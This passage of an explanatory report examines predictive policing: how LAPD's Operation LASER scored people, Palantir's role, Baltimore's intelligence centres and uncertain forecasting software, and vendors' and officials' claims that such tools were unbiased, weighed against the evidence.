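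Analysts then prepared a Chronic Offender Bulletin for each person, with a photograph, date of birth, address, nicknames, tattoos, arrest history, gang label, parole or probation status, vehicles and recent police contacts. Officers saw the bulletins at roll call or on their car computers. A notice at the top stated that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that, without additional specific facts, the bulletin could not justify a stop or an arrest. An early bulletin that Gamero and Swatt reproduced had a weaker warning, only that officers should not use it as the "sole basis" for detaining someone.

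### What earned points

The LAPD changed the rules in 2017. The original values come from the JSS and LAPD report, and the later ones from the LAPD's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), a two-page checklist for analysts.

| Factor | Original rules | October 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in the last two years |
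| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

The sociologist Sarah Brayne independently recorded the original values in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), which drew on two and a half years of fieldwork with the LAPD, including interviews and rides in patrol cars. In a division in the south of the city, she found the same four five-point items, but an officer there told her that analysts gave "one point for every police contact", with no mention of quality.

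The largest uncertainty in the system is what counted as a quality contact. LAPD staff told the Inspector General's office that it meant an interview card on which the officer had described an incident involving a gun. None of the documents the department handed over defined the term, and the only guidance in the 2017 checklist is a note reading "Primarily FIs", meaning field interview cards. An officer in Brayne's study gave an example that involved no gun: a man might be stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for not using his turn signal, "so that's two points". He thought such stops were useful because they showed who was active on the streets. Police can reasonably want to know that, but the information also depends on where officers are and whom they choose to stop.

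Under the original rules, contacts mattered most at the top of the list. The four other items were worth at most 20 points in total. The highest scorer in Newton had 31 points and everyone in the top ten had more than 25, so each of the ten must have had at least six contacts, and the highest scorer at least 11. The officer who explained the system to Brayne called contacts "the important one" because analysts needed "something to pull them apart".

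### How stops could outweigh violence

Suppose a man has three robbery arrests in the last two years, one of them with a handgun. He has no interview cards or gang label and is not on parole or probation. Under the original rules he gets five points for violent crime and five for the handgun, a total of ten. His second and third robbery arrests add no points.

The second man was arrested once, for assault, five years ago, and has never had a gun. He gets five points for the assault. Officers have since stopped him six times for minor traffic and pedestrian violations and filled in a card each time, which adds six points. His total of 11 ranks him above the man with three recent robberies, who has 10.

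The 2017 rules reverse the order. The first man gets 15 points for his three arrests and five for the gun incident, a total of 20. The second man's assault is now too old to count, so he has only the six points from the stops. This was an improvement, because repeated violence now counted for more than a single offence and old offences dropped out.

But the new rules did not limit points from contacts, and five cards still added as many points as an arrest for violence. The second man would need 21 cards to overtake the first. That would be unusual, but the LAPD's database contained several people with 20 to 45 contacts.

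If analysts counted only cards about gun incidents, the jaywalking stops would not matter and the second man would stay at the bottom under either set of rules. The example follows the practice that officers described to Brayne, which may well have differed between areas.

### What followed for a listed person

The area's commanding officer assigned each listed person to a unit, such as patrol or the gang squad, which had to report on progress every two weeks. The steps suggested in the LAPD checklist were sending the person a letter saying that police were aware of them, knocking on their door, and checking whether they had warrants or illegally owned a gun. Officers could also carry out parole and probation checks. The letter was optional, so a person could be on the list without knowing it.

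Patrol officers were to look out for three or four of the people listed. According to the checklist, officers who saw them "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate", and "in many situations" such stops "should be constitutional and legal", although the law requires this of every stop. But officers need no suspicion to approach someone for a voluntary conversation, and one officer in Brayne's research described filling in a card as the person answered his questions.

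In Newton, the ten highest-ranked people became the main targets for patrol and special units, which used surveillance and licence plate readers to find them. An officer told Brayne that undercover units watched higher scorers every day, partly to catch them committing a crime and partly to show them that the police knew who they were.

The stops that followed a high score could raise it further, since a new card could mean a new point and old contacts expired only after two years. In CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*, Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked, if officers have instructions to find and stop you, "how are you ever going to get off the list?" It is much less clear how often stops raised scores. The Inspector General's office found that most listed people had few if any contacts with police through the programme, often because officers could not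 find them. The documents gave analysts little guidance on removing anyone except people in custody, whom they replaced with a back-up.

### What Palantir added

In 2011, the LAPD began using software from Palantir, a data company that the CIA's venture capital fund had helped to finance. Before that, an officer who wanted someone's criminal record, vehicle and traffic tickets had to search a separate system for each. With Palantir, analysts could search crime reports, arrests, interview cards, calls to the police and licence plate readings in one place. In Newton, this cut the time to produce a bulletin from about an hour to between three and five minutes.

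Analysts still had to count the arrests and contacts in the results and add up the score themselves. Palantir's dashboards showed commanders how much crime had happened in each zone and how long police cars had spent there. The Inspector General's office put the cost of these dashboards, which the LAPD also used for other work, at about $1.8 million a year. That is twice what the department spent directly on LASER in eight years.

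Palantir also extended surveillance to people connected to high scorers. Brayne saw diagrams linking a high scorer to relatives, partners, colleagues, cars and phone numbers. Someone could appear in a diagram without ever having dealt with the police, and officers could ask for an alert the next time anyone in the network had contact with police.

Joining records also makes mistakes easier to spread. *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an Intercept article about Brayne's later book, reports that she watched a Palantir engineer search 140 million records for an imaginary man in a black four-door car. The engineer narrowed the search to 13 people, partly by guessing the man's build and the car's age. When Brayne asked what happened if the system picked the wrong person, the engineer replied, "I don't know."

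### A points sheet that made predictions

A LASER score was simple enough to calculate by hand. Officers and consultants chose the weights, which were round numbers. A machine learning program would have compared many people's records with what they did later, and set each weight according to how well that factor predicted violence. PredPol did something like this for places when it re-estimated its parameters every morning. Nobody appears to have estimated whether a gang label carries the same risk as a handgun arrest, or five times the risk of a street stop, as the LASER weights implied.

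Brayne saw the points as a numerical version of judgements that police had always made. The points appealed to police partly for legal reasons. An officer told her that the division did not want to look as if it was building a database of gang members, and that the points were a way to "make sure everything is right on the front end".

It was still person-based prediction, because analysts ranked individuals by supposed risk and police acted on the ranking before any new crime. The 2017 checklist calls the people on the bulletins persons of interest, not suspects, and tells analysts to look for someone who "could be engaged in violent criminal behavior". Some officers also saw it as prediction and disliked it. One captain told Brayne it was "a civil liberties nightmare" and ruled out using it, but his division adopted it after he left.

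Gamero and Swatt's slides contain a rough check of whether the scores predicted anything. Between August 2011 and June 2012, police arrested at least once 68 percent of the 88 people on Newton's first list with 15 points or more, and 73 percent of the 37 with lower scores. The gap is small enough to be chance, and arrests are a poor measure when police are already looking for the people on the list. Analysts had also selected everyone in the comparison, so it cannot show whether listed people were riskier than those the analysts left out. But police gave the highest scorers the most attention, which should have raised their arrest rate, and it was still no higher than the rate for the others on the list.

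## What Baltimore announced in 2018 and what it built

Baltimore's police tested forecasts of where robberies would happen in Southwest Baltimore for six weeks in early 2012, six years before they announced their intelligence centres. Christine Eith, who analysed the trial, found that nearly 75 percent of sergeants and patrol officers thought the forecasts were unhelpful.

That figure measures opinion, and a good forecast can seem useless when the blocks it picks are quiet, as happened in Foothill. But few officers will keep driving to places they see no point in visiting.

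### Earlier forecasts in the city

Two University of Baltimore researchers had already worked on predicting homicides and shootings, a harder problem than robbery. In July 2011 Darling and Stanley (2011), in *Predicting Homicides and Shootings and Allocating Police Resources to Prevent Them*, presented a model meant to identify, each week, the parts of three high-crime districts where these crimes were most likely. They divided the Eastern, Western and Northwestern districts into hexagons a tenth of a mile across, each covering nearly the same area as a PredPol box.

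Their first model scored each hexagon on 21 variables, three for each of seven kinds of record. The records were homicides and shootings, armed assaults, armed robberies, and calls about aggravated assaults, armed people and two types of drug activity. The three variables were the past year's count in the hexagon, the past year's count in the six hexagons around it, and the change in the most recent week.

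Darling and Stanley measured accuracy by the chance that the model had scored a hexagon with a shooting that week higher than one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the Eastern District, the model scored 0.717 on the year of data used to build it, but 0.655 on the year before. They attributed the difference to overfitting. The district had only 72 homicides and shootings in the year used to build the model, so with 21 variables it had fit chance patterns from that year along with any lasting ones.

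They then cut the model to three variables: armed assaults in the surrounding hexagons over the past year, calls about aggravated assaults in the hexagon itself over the past year, and the latest change in those calls. It scored 0.697 on the year they built it from and 0.680 on the year before, when the top-scoring quarter of hexagons contained 52 percent of the homicides and shootings. The researchers had picked the three variables after seeing how different models did on both years, so the second year was not a clean test. Dropping the drug calls probably made the model less dependent on where officers had been looking for drugs.

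The slides also proposed giving the top-scoring tenth of hexagons a quarter of the district's police resources, and the bottom half another quarter. Darling and Stanley expected the places where homicides happened to have two to three times the police resources they would have under an even spread. Their figures for the earlier year give an average of about 1.4 times for homicides and shootings, because 37 of the 77 happened in hexagons that would have received an even share of police or half of one. The top tenth, about 18 hexagons at a time, had 17 homicides and shootings that year, or one every three weeks. There is no sign that the police adopted the model.

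The state of Maryland was also making forecasts about people in the city. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote software to predict which people on probation or parole were most likely to kill or be killed. Omnia, a magazine of his university, named Maryland as a user, and ABC News reported that Baltimore already had the software (Bland, in *Pre-Crime Technology To Be Used In Washington D.C.; Software Predicts Criminal Behavior*). The forecasts helped set how closely officials supervised each person, according to Cournoyer, in *Crime-Prediction Software Guiding Parole Reform in States*. These accounts rely heavily on Berk, but they agree with each other.

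Berk told Cournoyer that in a test on offenders from 2006, the program had a 75 percent success rate in identifying who would kill and be killed. That figure means little without the number of people the program wrongly flagged. Parole and probation supervision is also separate from policing, but Route Fifty's *Predictive analysis grows as crime-prediction tool* (2013) described Berk's software as something police departments were adding.

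### The plan and its four commissioners

Baltimore had 342 homicides in 2017, or 343 by some counts. The Eastern and Western police districts accounted for 104 of them, according to The Trace's *Baltimore Hits Pause on Gun Violence Command Centers* (2020). Police Commissioner Kevin Davis sought help from Sean Malinowski, who had run the first PredPol trial in Foothill. Malinowski was by then an LAPD deputy chief and had helped Chicago's police build district rooms called Strategic Decision Support Centers in early 2017.

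The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, which had also funded Operation LASER, arranged for Malinowski and a team of experts to advise Baltimore between January and June 2018. Its record, BJA NTTAC's *Baltimore PD Crimefighting Strategy Assessment*, lists Davis as the contact and describes the aim as finding strategies to reduce crime, particularly violent crime. The description does not mention forecasting software. The field for whether the advice supported an evidence-based or promising practice is marked "No", though this may only be the default.

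Mayor Catherine Pugh fired Davis on 19 January 2018, after three years in which the murder rate had not fallen, and appointed Darryl De Sousa. Pugh and De Sousa kept the plan, and on 4 April they announced that the Eastern and Western districts would each have a Strategic Decision Support Center, fully operational by 1 June. De Sousa said analysts would use algorithms to work out where crime was most likely, and Baltimore Fishbowl (2018) reported that he promised to share those algorithms eventually. Asked about the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, Pugh said, "We're modeling what we saw in L.A., what is now happening in Chicago".

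In May, De Sousa resigned over unpaid taxes. Within days, Gary Tuggle, the acting commissioner, committed to the launch during a visit by Chicago's police superintendent, Eddie Johnson. "It works, we know it works," Tuggle said of predictive policing, according to WMAR 2 News' *Baltimore and Chicago police chiefs swap notes on predictive policing*. He must have meant that it worked elsewhere, since neither Baltimore centre had opened. A fourth commissioner, Michael Harrison, took over in March 2019, so none of the three men who had planned or launched the centres was in charge for most of the centres' first full year.

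Baltimore was already concentrating police on small areas by other means. The city's Violence Reduction Initiative began in November 2017 with five zones and had seven by February 2018, according to *Tracking Data, Fighting Crime*, a Harvard teaching case by Lundberg, Moore and colleagues (2019). The zones covered 2.3 percent of the city and had 20 percent of its violent crime. Each had its own police officers, and officials from as many as 14 agencies met at eight every morning to deal with shootings, broken streetlights, abandoned cars and problem businesses. The initiative used no forecasting software. Some of its zones were in the Eastern and Western districts, so any change in crime there after the centres opened could have more than one cause.

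### Inside an intelligence centre

The Eastern District's centre was a corner room with giant monitors in the police station, and the Western's was in a recently renovated building. Both centres gave district officers the cameras and data that had previously been at headquarters. The table shows how far each part had come. It is based mainly on WMAR 2 News' *Baltimore police trying to stop crime before it happens*, which described the rooms shortly before they opened.

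| Part | Planned use | When it came into use |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Showing analysts the scene of an incident | Already running |
| Records of past crimes | Input for the forecasts | Already available |
| Licence plate readers on patrol cars | Further data for the centre | Newly installed in spring 2018 |
| Gunshot sensors | Alerting officers to gunfire | 1 June 2018 in West Baltimore, later in East Baltimore |
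| Analysts | Studying the data alongside police | In training in spring 2018 |
| Forecasting algorithm | Choosing places to patrol | No public start date |

The gunshot sensors are the best-documented part. ShotSpotter, the company that makes them, had microphones on light posts and buildings that recorded bangs and sent the recordings to its audio analysts in Newark, California. If the analysts judged a sound to be gunfire, an officer in Baltimore got an alert on a phone app 30 seconds to a minute after the shot, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *ShotSpotter audio sensors deployed in East, West Baltimore*. Analysts at the district centre could then direct officers to the location and pull up footage from the nearest camera.

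The police announced on 1 June 2018 that testing was complete and the system was running. Tuggle said it would cover West Baltimore first, according to the local radio station WEAA (2018). The police planned to cover five square miles in each half of the city. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charitable organisation, paid for the service at first, and the city later approved $759,500 to keep it for another year, according to CBS News' *Baltimore OKs $760K Contract Extension For ShotSpotter Program*.

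Gunshot sensors detect shots after they are fired and do not forecast them. Their alerts could improve forecasts, because residents do not report most gunfire, but could also distort them. The sensors covered ten of Baltimore's 81 square miles, so a program that learned from the alerts would find more gunfire there than in areas without microphones, even if the true rate were the same. It is unclear whether Baltimore ever used the alerts this way.

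The forecasts were to follow the method used in Chicago. The software there combined past crimes with live camera and shooting data, the locations of businesses and roads, and the weather. With help from analysts, it produced a map for the next shift with red boxes around the places at highest risk. WMAR 2 News gave the size of the boxes as 500 square feet, but presumably meant 500 feet on a side, like PredPol's.

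De Sousa said officers would hear about the forecast places at roll call and go to them for a set period unless an emergency called them away. Malinowski said they would ideally spend ten or fifteen minutes there, talking to residents or looking into anything suspicious, to deny would-be offenders the opportunity. He had introduced nearly the same routine in Foothill. The roll-call briefing may have mattered more in Baltimore, whose patrol cars had no computers in 2016. When the department started installing computers, it planned to put the first 90 in the Northwestern and Northeastern districts, neither of which had a centre.

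The plan also needed officers with time to spare. Baltimore's force had lost 600 officers in two years, according to Lundberg and colleagues. Even in the much larger LAPD, officers were spending little time in PredPol's boxes by 2019. Baltimore has not published comparable figures on how often its officers went to forecast places or how long they spent there.

### From patrol boxes to case files

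The centres were working by 2019, their first full year. The Trace found that police used the centres' intelligence to decide where to send officers, and shared it with groups that try to talk people out of violence before a shooting. James Timpson of Roca Baltimore, one of these groups, said officers who saw one of its young people doing something wrong would sometimes tell Roca instead of making an arrest. This use of the cameras is gentler than any in the April 2018 announcement and does not require an algorithm.

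Department documents call the renamed rooms Baltimore City Intelligence Centers (BCICs), though some use "Community" in place of "City". The University of Maryland placed an analyst in a centre in the Southwestern District to help officers identify people and places at high risk of violence. The city paused the programme in 2020, but by June 2022 the police listed centres in the Western, Eastern, Southwestern and Central districts, and planned to have one in every district by June 2023.

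That expansion did not happen on time. A case study by the National Public Safety Partnership, a Justice Department programme that advised Baltimore from 2019 to September 2023, listed three working centres and still described the citywide network as a plan. According to the case study, visits to Chicago made through the partnership influenced the creation of the BCICs, but this can only be true of the later centres, because the first two opened before Baltimore joined.

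By then the centres did a different job, and neither the case study nor a later evaluation included forecasting in its description of that job. Their staff included prosecutors and caseworkers as well as analysts and police. The case study described their main role as gathering intelligence and managing cases. The evaluation, *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (Lawrence, Peterson and March, 2025), described their purpose as strengthening criminal investigations and supporting patrols directed to particular places.

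By 2022 the focus had moved towards people. The police used the centres' analysts to identify members of violent drug organisations and keep lists of them up to date. The centres also supplied intelligence to the city's Group Violence Reduction Strategy, which looks for people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officials, police and community members then contact them and offer services such as housing help and job support. By December 2022 the programme had made 132 referrals to these services, and 71 people had accepted.

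This is close to person-based prediction and, like the Chronic Offender Bulletins of Operation LASER, starts from police intelligence about individuals. But no public account of the Baltimore strategy describes a points system or a ranking, so it is unclear whether analysts scored people or picked out names they knew. The people identified in Baltimore also learn of the police attention, whereas LASER's letters were optional.

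### Which forecasting software?

The city had not chosen its forecasting software when Pugh announced the centres in April 2018. That October, Caroline Haskins, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, requested PredPol records from Baltimore County's police, citing a report that the Baltimore Police Department had used the software or was going to (Haskins (2018), in *Predpol documents, Baltimore (Baltimore County Police Department)*). The county force, which is separate from the city's and serves the surrounding suburbs, replied that it did not use PredPol. This did not settle whether the city did.

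In November 2018, Mark Harris asked the Baltimore Police Department for all records since 2012 on PredPol's effectiveness and value for money. After several reminders, an official replied that, according to the director of information technology, the department "does not make use of the PredPol system" (Harris (2018), in *Effectiveness of PredPol predictive policing systems (Baltimore Police Department)*).

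This is good evidence that PredPol was not running in the Baltimore centres when the official wrote. But Harris had also asked about pilots and studies going back to 2012, and the answer is in the present tense, so it does not rule out an earlier trial. It also does not cover other companies' products.

ShotSpotter was one possible supplier of forecasts, since it had just bought a predictive policing firm and Baltimore already dealt with it. On 1 November 2018, Haskins asked the city's police for any algorithms connected with ShotSpotter, along with contracts and accuracy tests (Haskins (2018), in *Shotspotter documents, Baltimore*). The police eventually sent a letter and some documents, but the published correspondence does not name a forecasting product.

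The consent decree requires the police to disclose new enforcement technology before using it. The resulting list, the Baltimore Police Department's *New Technology Initiatives* (2021), was still being updated in November 2024. It includes ShotSpotter, drones, a device that imitates a cell tower, and a motion sensor that cost $4,999.20. It does not include forecasting software, which should be listed if the department bought any after April 2017.

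But the list is incomplete. It also omits the plate readers that WMAR 2 News described as newly installed on patrol cars in 2018. The department might also have considered a forecasting program an analyst's tool rather than enforcement technology. Even so, disclosures, contracts and press conferences document ShotSpotter, and there is no similar record for a forecasting product.

The main evidence on the other side is a University of Maryland page about the analyst it placed in the Southwestern centre, the Maryland Crime Research and Innovation Center's *MCRIC Partners with Baltimore Police Department to Reduce Crime*. The page lists "predictive policing" among the centres' new technologies, between mobile devices and gunshot detection, but does not name a product. The preceding paragraphs describe Chicago's centres, on which Baltimore modelled its own, and credit them with a sustained fall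 in violent crime, so the list may describe what such centres generally contain. It may also be an accurate description of Baltimore's centres by researchers who were working with the city's police.

It is unclear from the public record which forecasting software Baltimore used, or whether the centres ever ran any. Some later accounts list Baltimore among the users of predictive policing because of announcements made in spring 2018. Those announcements are evidence only of a plan, since the centres had not yet opened and officials were describing what the algorithm would do.

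The department could map crime without buying a forecasting product. Its web page *GIS Unit* describes maps of where calls are densest, comparisons of one month with the next, and counts of gun incidents on each block. The unit also makes "space-time cubes", which divide the city into small areas and the calendar into short periods, then test whether each combination had significantly more or less crime than the rest. The closest thing to a forecast is a study of robberies in 2018 that lists "areas of high probability". These are all ordinary hot spot analysis, or a short step beyond it. Analysts in the centres could have used similar maps to brief patrols, and officials could easily have called the result predictive.

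The patrol plans that the department did publish relied on past crime. In its July 2019 strategy, the department promised "focused patrol areas" created by data, according to Conduit Street's *City's Police Commissioner Releases New Crime Reduction Plan* (2019). The Baltimore Police Department's *BPD Short Term Deployment Strategy* (2022) described a new set of these areas, placed where the most homicides, shootings, robberies and aggravated assaults involving guns had occurred over five years. A patrol officer's zone covered at most four square blocks. Officers had to tell dispatchers what they were doing in a zone, where, and for how long, so that the department could calculate how much policing each zone received.

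The zones, together with larger ones for special squads, covered about 5 percent of the city and had about 33 percent of its gun violence over the five years. The department had drawn the zones around those same crimes, so they were bound to contain a large share of them. Testing whether the zones predict gun violence would require counting the shootings inside them after June 2022.

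## The claims that the tools were unbiased

People who called predictive policing unbiased could mean that the software did not use residents' race as an input, that police records gave a fair picture of crime, or that the resulting patrols treated neighbourhoods fairly. Software can meet the first standard and fail the other two, even without bad intentions. Robinson and Koepke explained that statisticians call data biased if it over- or under-represents something, whatever the reason.

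### What PredPol promised

PredPol made the broadest claims. In a blog post about the film *Minority Report*, PredPol (2014) wrote that its software used no personal or demographic information and so "does not pose any personal privacy or profiling concerns". Its product description on Govlaunch, a directory of technology for local governments, claims that leaving out such data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other methods.

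PredPol (2019) published a list of "myths" about itself in March 2019, two days before the date of the Inspector General's review of the LAPD's programmes. The first myth was that it profiled people. The company wrote that its information came "directly from the victim of the crime itself", and that successful deterrence meant "no crime, no victim, and nobody to arrest".

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, PredPol's marketing manager, Emmy Rey, presented its software as part of the remedy. Rey wrote that PredPol's founding premise was to make policing better by providing "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability", according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020). The LAPD had dropped the product a few weeks before Floyd's death. The company later reissued the statement under its new name, Geolitica,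 and Prospect's *The dangerous rise of policing by algorithm* quoted its description of data as "objective, agreed-upon facts".

In a 2018 paper with Matthew Valasik, PredPol's founders Brantingham and Mohler acknowledged that "careful attention needs to be paid to whether predictive policing produces biased arrests". The company's marketing did not include this caution.

### What officials promised

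The LAPD's claims were less sweeping. The department called its data-driven methods objective and critical to public safety, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Chief Michel Moore told the Police Commission in April 2019 that eliminating PredPol would "disadvantage" officers. He also promised a new manual with "fair and defendable" rules.

In Baltimore, Commissioner De Sousa made promises about how officers would behave. In *Baltimore Leaders Turn To Predictive Policing To Prevent Crime*, a CBS Baltimore reporter asked him whether the software would bring back the city's old style of policing. He replied "100 percent not" and said he knew what zero tolerance had brought to the city. If officers had to make an arrest, he said, "we didn't do our job properly".

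He also promised to be open with residents, saying "We're gonna let them know exactly what this is," according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Pugh, De Sousa tout violence reductions, outline summer plans for predictive policing* (2018). Mayor Pugh argued for the software by citing gains in Los Angeles and Chicago. Neither said in these remarks that the software was free of racial bias.

There is no public record of a vendor telling Baltimore that its tool was unbiased. After meeting De Sousa, a board of lawyers who write opinions for the Daily Record, a Maryland newspaper, described the software as "yet-to-be-selected" in *Predictive policing problems* (27 April 2018). *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) mentions Los Angeles and Baltimore together and adds that some of the systems "were advertised as being unbiased".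 Such advertising is well documented for PredPol, but the Baltimore police denied using it.

PredPol's assurances might not have applied to Baltimore's plan. According to the lawyers, the software would use bus routes, weather and school dismissal times, and might forecast who would commit a crime or be the victim of one. Forecasts about individuals need personal data, and PredPol presented itself as safe because it did not use any.

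The promises come down to four claims that evidence could support or refute.

| Claim | Who made it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The software uses no racial or personal data | PredPol, 2014 and 2019 | Location can stand in for race |
| It relies on crimes that victims report | PredPol, 2019 and 2021 | Reporting differs between areas |
| It replaces officers' hunches | PredPol, 2020; the LAPD, by calling its methods objective | People choose the crime types |
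| It leads to visible patrol, not arrests | PredPol, 2014 to 2020; De Sousa, 2018 | Patrols generate stops |

### No racial or personal data

PredPol described its inputs accurately. Unlike Operation LASER, PredPol used no personal data, so it could not rank one resident above another. RAND agreed that forecasting hot spots raises few privacy problems, except where a forecast points to a single address whose owner or residents are easy to identify.

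The claim about civil rights is much weaker, because location is correlated with race in a segregated city. If 15 of a shift's 20 boxes are in a mostly Black district, police will send most of their extra patrols there, even though the software has no record of anyone's race. Adam Schuessler, deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using PredPol, told The Markup that he likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy".

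Such a pattern is not automatically unfair. If the district has three-quarters of the city's burglaries, its residents may want three-quarters of the burglary patrols. But the forecast's fairness then depends on how accurately the records reflect crime, and leaving out race does not make them more accurate.

Vendors don't need demographic data to make a forecast, but finding out who lives in the areas it marks does require that data. Robinson and Koepke gathered public information on ten systems and found no sign that any of them included an assessment of racial impact.

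### Crimes that victims report

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup in 2021 that victims of burglary or car theft will probably report the crime. If forecasts used only such reports, patrols could not create new data just by being in an area. This argument is strongest for Los Angeles, because by 2019 the LAPD forecast only vehicle crimes, which police learn about mainly from victims.

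Most crimes still go unreported. Police learned of about 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, according to federal surveys. This matters more because reporting rates differ from place to place.

White victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, according to survey figures cited by The Markup, and people earning $50,000 or more a year reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. If poorer residents report 50 of every 100 crimes, richer ones report 44, so a box in a poor area would rank above an equally burgled box in a rich one. These figures contradict critics' common assumption that people who distrust the police report less, which would hide crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

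A gap of this size could affect which of two similar boxes appears on the day's map, but it could not by itself explain why some neighbourhoods had thousands of forecasts and others had almost none. The racial comparison also concerns violent crime, which the LAPD did not forecast with PredPol.

A simpler problem is that PredPol's data did not come only from victims. The Los Angeles records included crimes that officers had discovered. In Elgin, according to Schuessler, the data included emergency calls and incidents that led to arrests at a low-income housing complex. Some of those arrests were for outstanding warrants or trespassing.

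### A formula instead of a hunch

PredPol's promise of "less bias" implied a comparison with officers deciding for themselves where to go. RAND's guide drew a similar contrast, describing forecasting as "objective, scientific, reproducible, and free from individual bias and error" and prediction as mostly intuitive. The best argument for a formula is that its calculations aren't influenced by an officer's grudge against a block or by a rumour. The same records and settings always produce the same boxes, so an outsider who has both can check the result by running the formula again, which isn't possible with an officer's hunch.

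But people decide which crimes to put into the formula. Azavea, which made a rival product called HunchLab, refused to forecast drug crimes and prostitution because the records depend heavily on whom police choose to target. It also left out rape, which victims often do not report and patrols are unlikely to deter.

PredPol let its customers choose which crimes to forecast. MacDonald said the company advised them against forecasting offences without a clear victim, such as drug crimes, but "if they decide to add other event types later that is up to them". Four agencies forecast drug crimes between 2018 and 2021, and the police chief of one, Piscataway in New Jersey, did not recall any such advice. In its listing on the police trade site Officer.com, *PredPol Inc*, the company had said its algorithms could predict drug incidents and gang activity, among other things.

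Customers could also overrule the forecasts. Geolitica said in 2021 that it had added "custom boxes" because commanders wanted more control over where officers went, and that some customers had then turned off the forecasts. Their officers still received boxes on a map, but police staff chose them. It is unclear whether the LAPD used this feature.

### Patrols instead of arrests

The promise of visible patrol probably appealed most in a city like Baltimore, with its history of mass arrests. If a passing patrol car deters a thief, there is no victim and no one goes to jail. PredPol wrote that it had its best results when departments told officers to stay visible in the boxes while answering their usual calls.

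The software could not make officers work this way. It chose locations, and the LAPD let officers decide what to do there. The company's own patent recommended enforcing the law against minor offences in high-risk areas, which is hard to reconcile with "nobody to arrest".

Robinson and Koepke found that police with forecasts tended to fall back on stops, citations and arrests. In Shreveport, Louisiana, officers in forecast areas stopped people for things like walking in the street where there was a pavement. The police in Greensboro, North Carolina, gave officers testing HunchLab little more guidance than to go to the forecast area, be visible and "do some stuff". Officers using PredPol, a different programme, got similarly loose instructions.

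On 11 February 2019 an LAPD officer stopped Corey Moses, a 41-year-old Black man, for smoking in a non-smoking area near a train station in MacArthur Park. PredPol had forecast crime there for that period. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. The LAPD did not answer The Markup's questions about whether the forecast had brought the officer there, so the software's role in the arrest is unknown. The Markup also compared arrest records with forecasts in 11 jurisdictions. It found that arrest rates in flagged areas were the same whether or not a forecast was in effect, which is some evidence that the forecasts themselves did not cause arrests.

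### The warnings that buyers had

RAND's 2013 guide thanks the Baltimore Police Department for detailed discussions, and Craig Uchida, whose firm helped design Los Angeles's LASER program, for reviewing the text.

The guide listed five pitfalls. The first was focusing on accuracy at the expense of usefulness. On RAND's map of Washington, D.C., the areas that would contain more than 99 percent of robberies covered over two-thirds of the city. The others were relying on poor data, misunderstanding the factors behind a forecast, neglecting evaluation, and overlooking civil and privacy rights.

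RAND's researchers found that very few of the practitioners they interviewed had checked whether their forecasts, or the police work based on them, were effective. RAND pointed out that a vendor could truthfully say crime fell after a city bought its software, even if crime would have fallen anyway. It also told buyers to ask whether a system displayed the records behind each forecast, since "the computer said so" was not an adequate explanation.

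RAND's warning about data was less useful on race. Its example of missing data was the National Mall, which looked free of robberies because other police forces patrolled it and kept the reports. Its example of systematic bias was overnight burglaries recorded at the hour when shopkeepers discovered them. A buyer could learn from the five pitfalls that records mislead, but not that relying on them might keep sending officers to the same Black or Latino neighbourhoods.

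Robinson and Koepke stated that risk explicitly in August 2016. They cited Bernard Harcourt, whose book *Against Prediction* uses the term "ratchet effect" for a feedback loop that gets worse each year.

How much a bias in arrest data grows depends on the rule for sending patrols. Suppose two areas have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year police made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other, only because they patrolled the first more. If they divide this year's patrols 60 to 40, they will make about the same arrests again, and the error will persist without growing. If they send every patrol to the area with more arrests, the next count will be about 100 to zero. PredPol mapped only the top 20 boxes, which is closer to the second rule, but the effect was weaker in Los Angeles because the LAPD chose to predict vehicle crimes.

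Robinson and Koepke also singled out the LAPD, writing that it had no public policy on how it used PredPol despite its record of racial profiling and years under a consent decree. Of the departments they surveyed, only Chicago's had published a policy for its forecasting system.

On 31 August 2016, the day the Upturn report came out, 17 organisations published a joint statement, the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016). The signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the NAACP and the Brennan Center for Justice. They argued that the tools could give policing a "misleading and undeserved imprimatur of impartiality", and raised six concerns:

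- Vendors and police kept the systems secret, which prevented an informed public debate.
- The systems measured reported crime and ignored other goals, such as community trust and less use of force.
- Forecasts could weaken constitutional rights. Police need specific grounds to stop someone, and "computer-driven hunches are no exception".
- Police used forecasts to intensify enforcement when they could have directed social services.
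- Most departments had not used similar tools to find officers at risk of misconduct.
- Nobody was monitoring the systems' racial impact.

The point about misconduct fits the LAPD less well, since its TEAMS II system already flagged officers with unusual records. The groups' claims also went beyond what anyone had yet measured. The evidence that forecasts intensified enforcement came from a few cities, and Robinson and Koepke called their own work a first step. But the groups' main demand, for independent testing before any department used a system widely, did not depend on whether forecasts intensified enforcement. By then the LAPD had been using PredPol for nearly five years. Baltimore announced its plan 19 months later, so its officials had time to read both documents and the Justice Department's findings on their own police, which came out in the same month as the documents.

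### "Tech-washing" and the comparison with people

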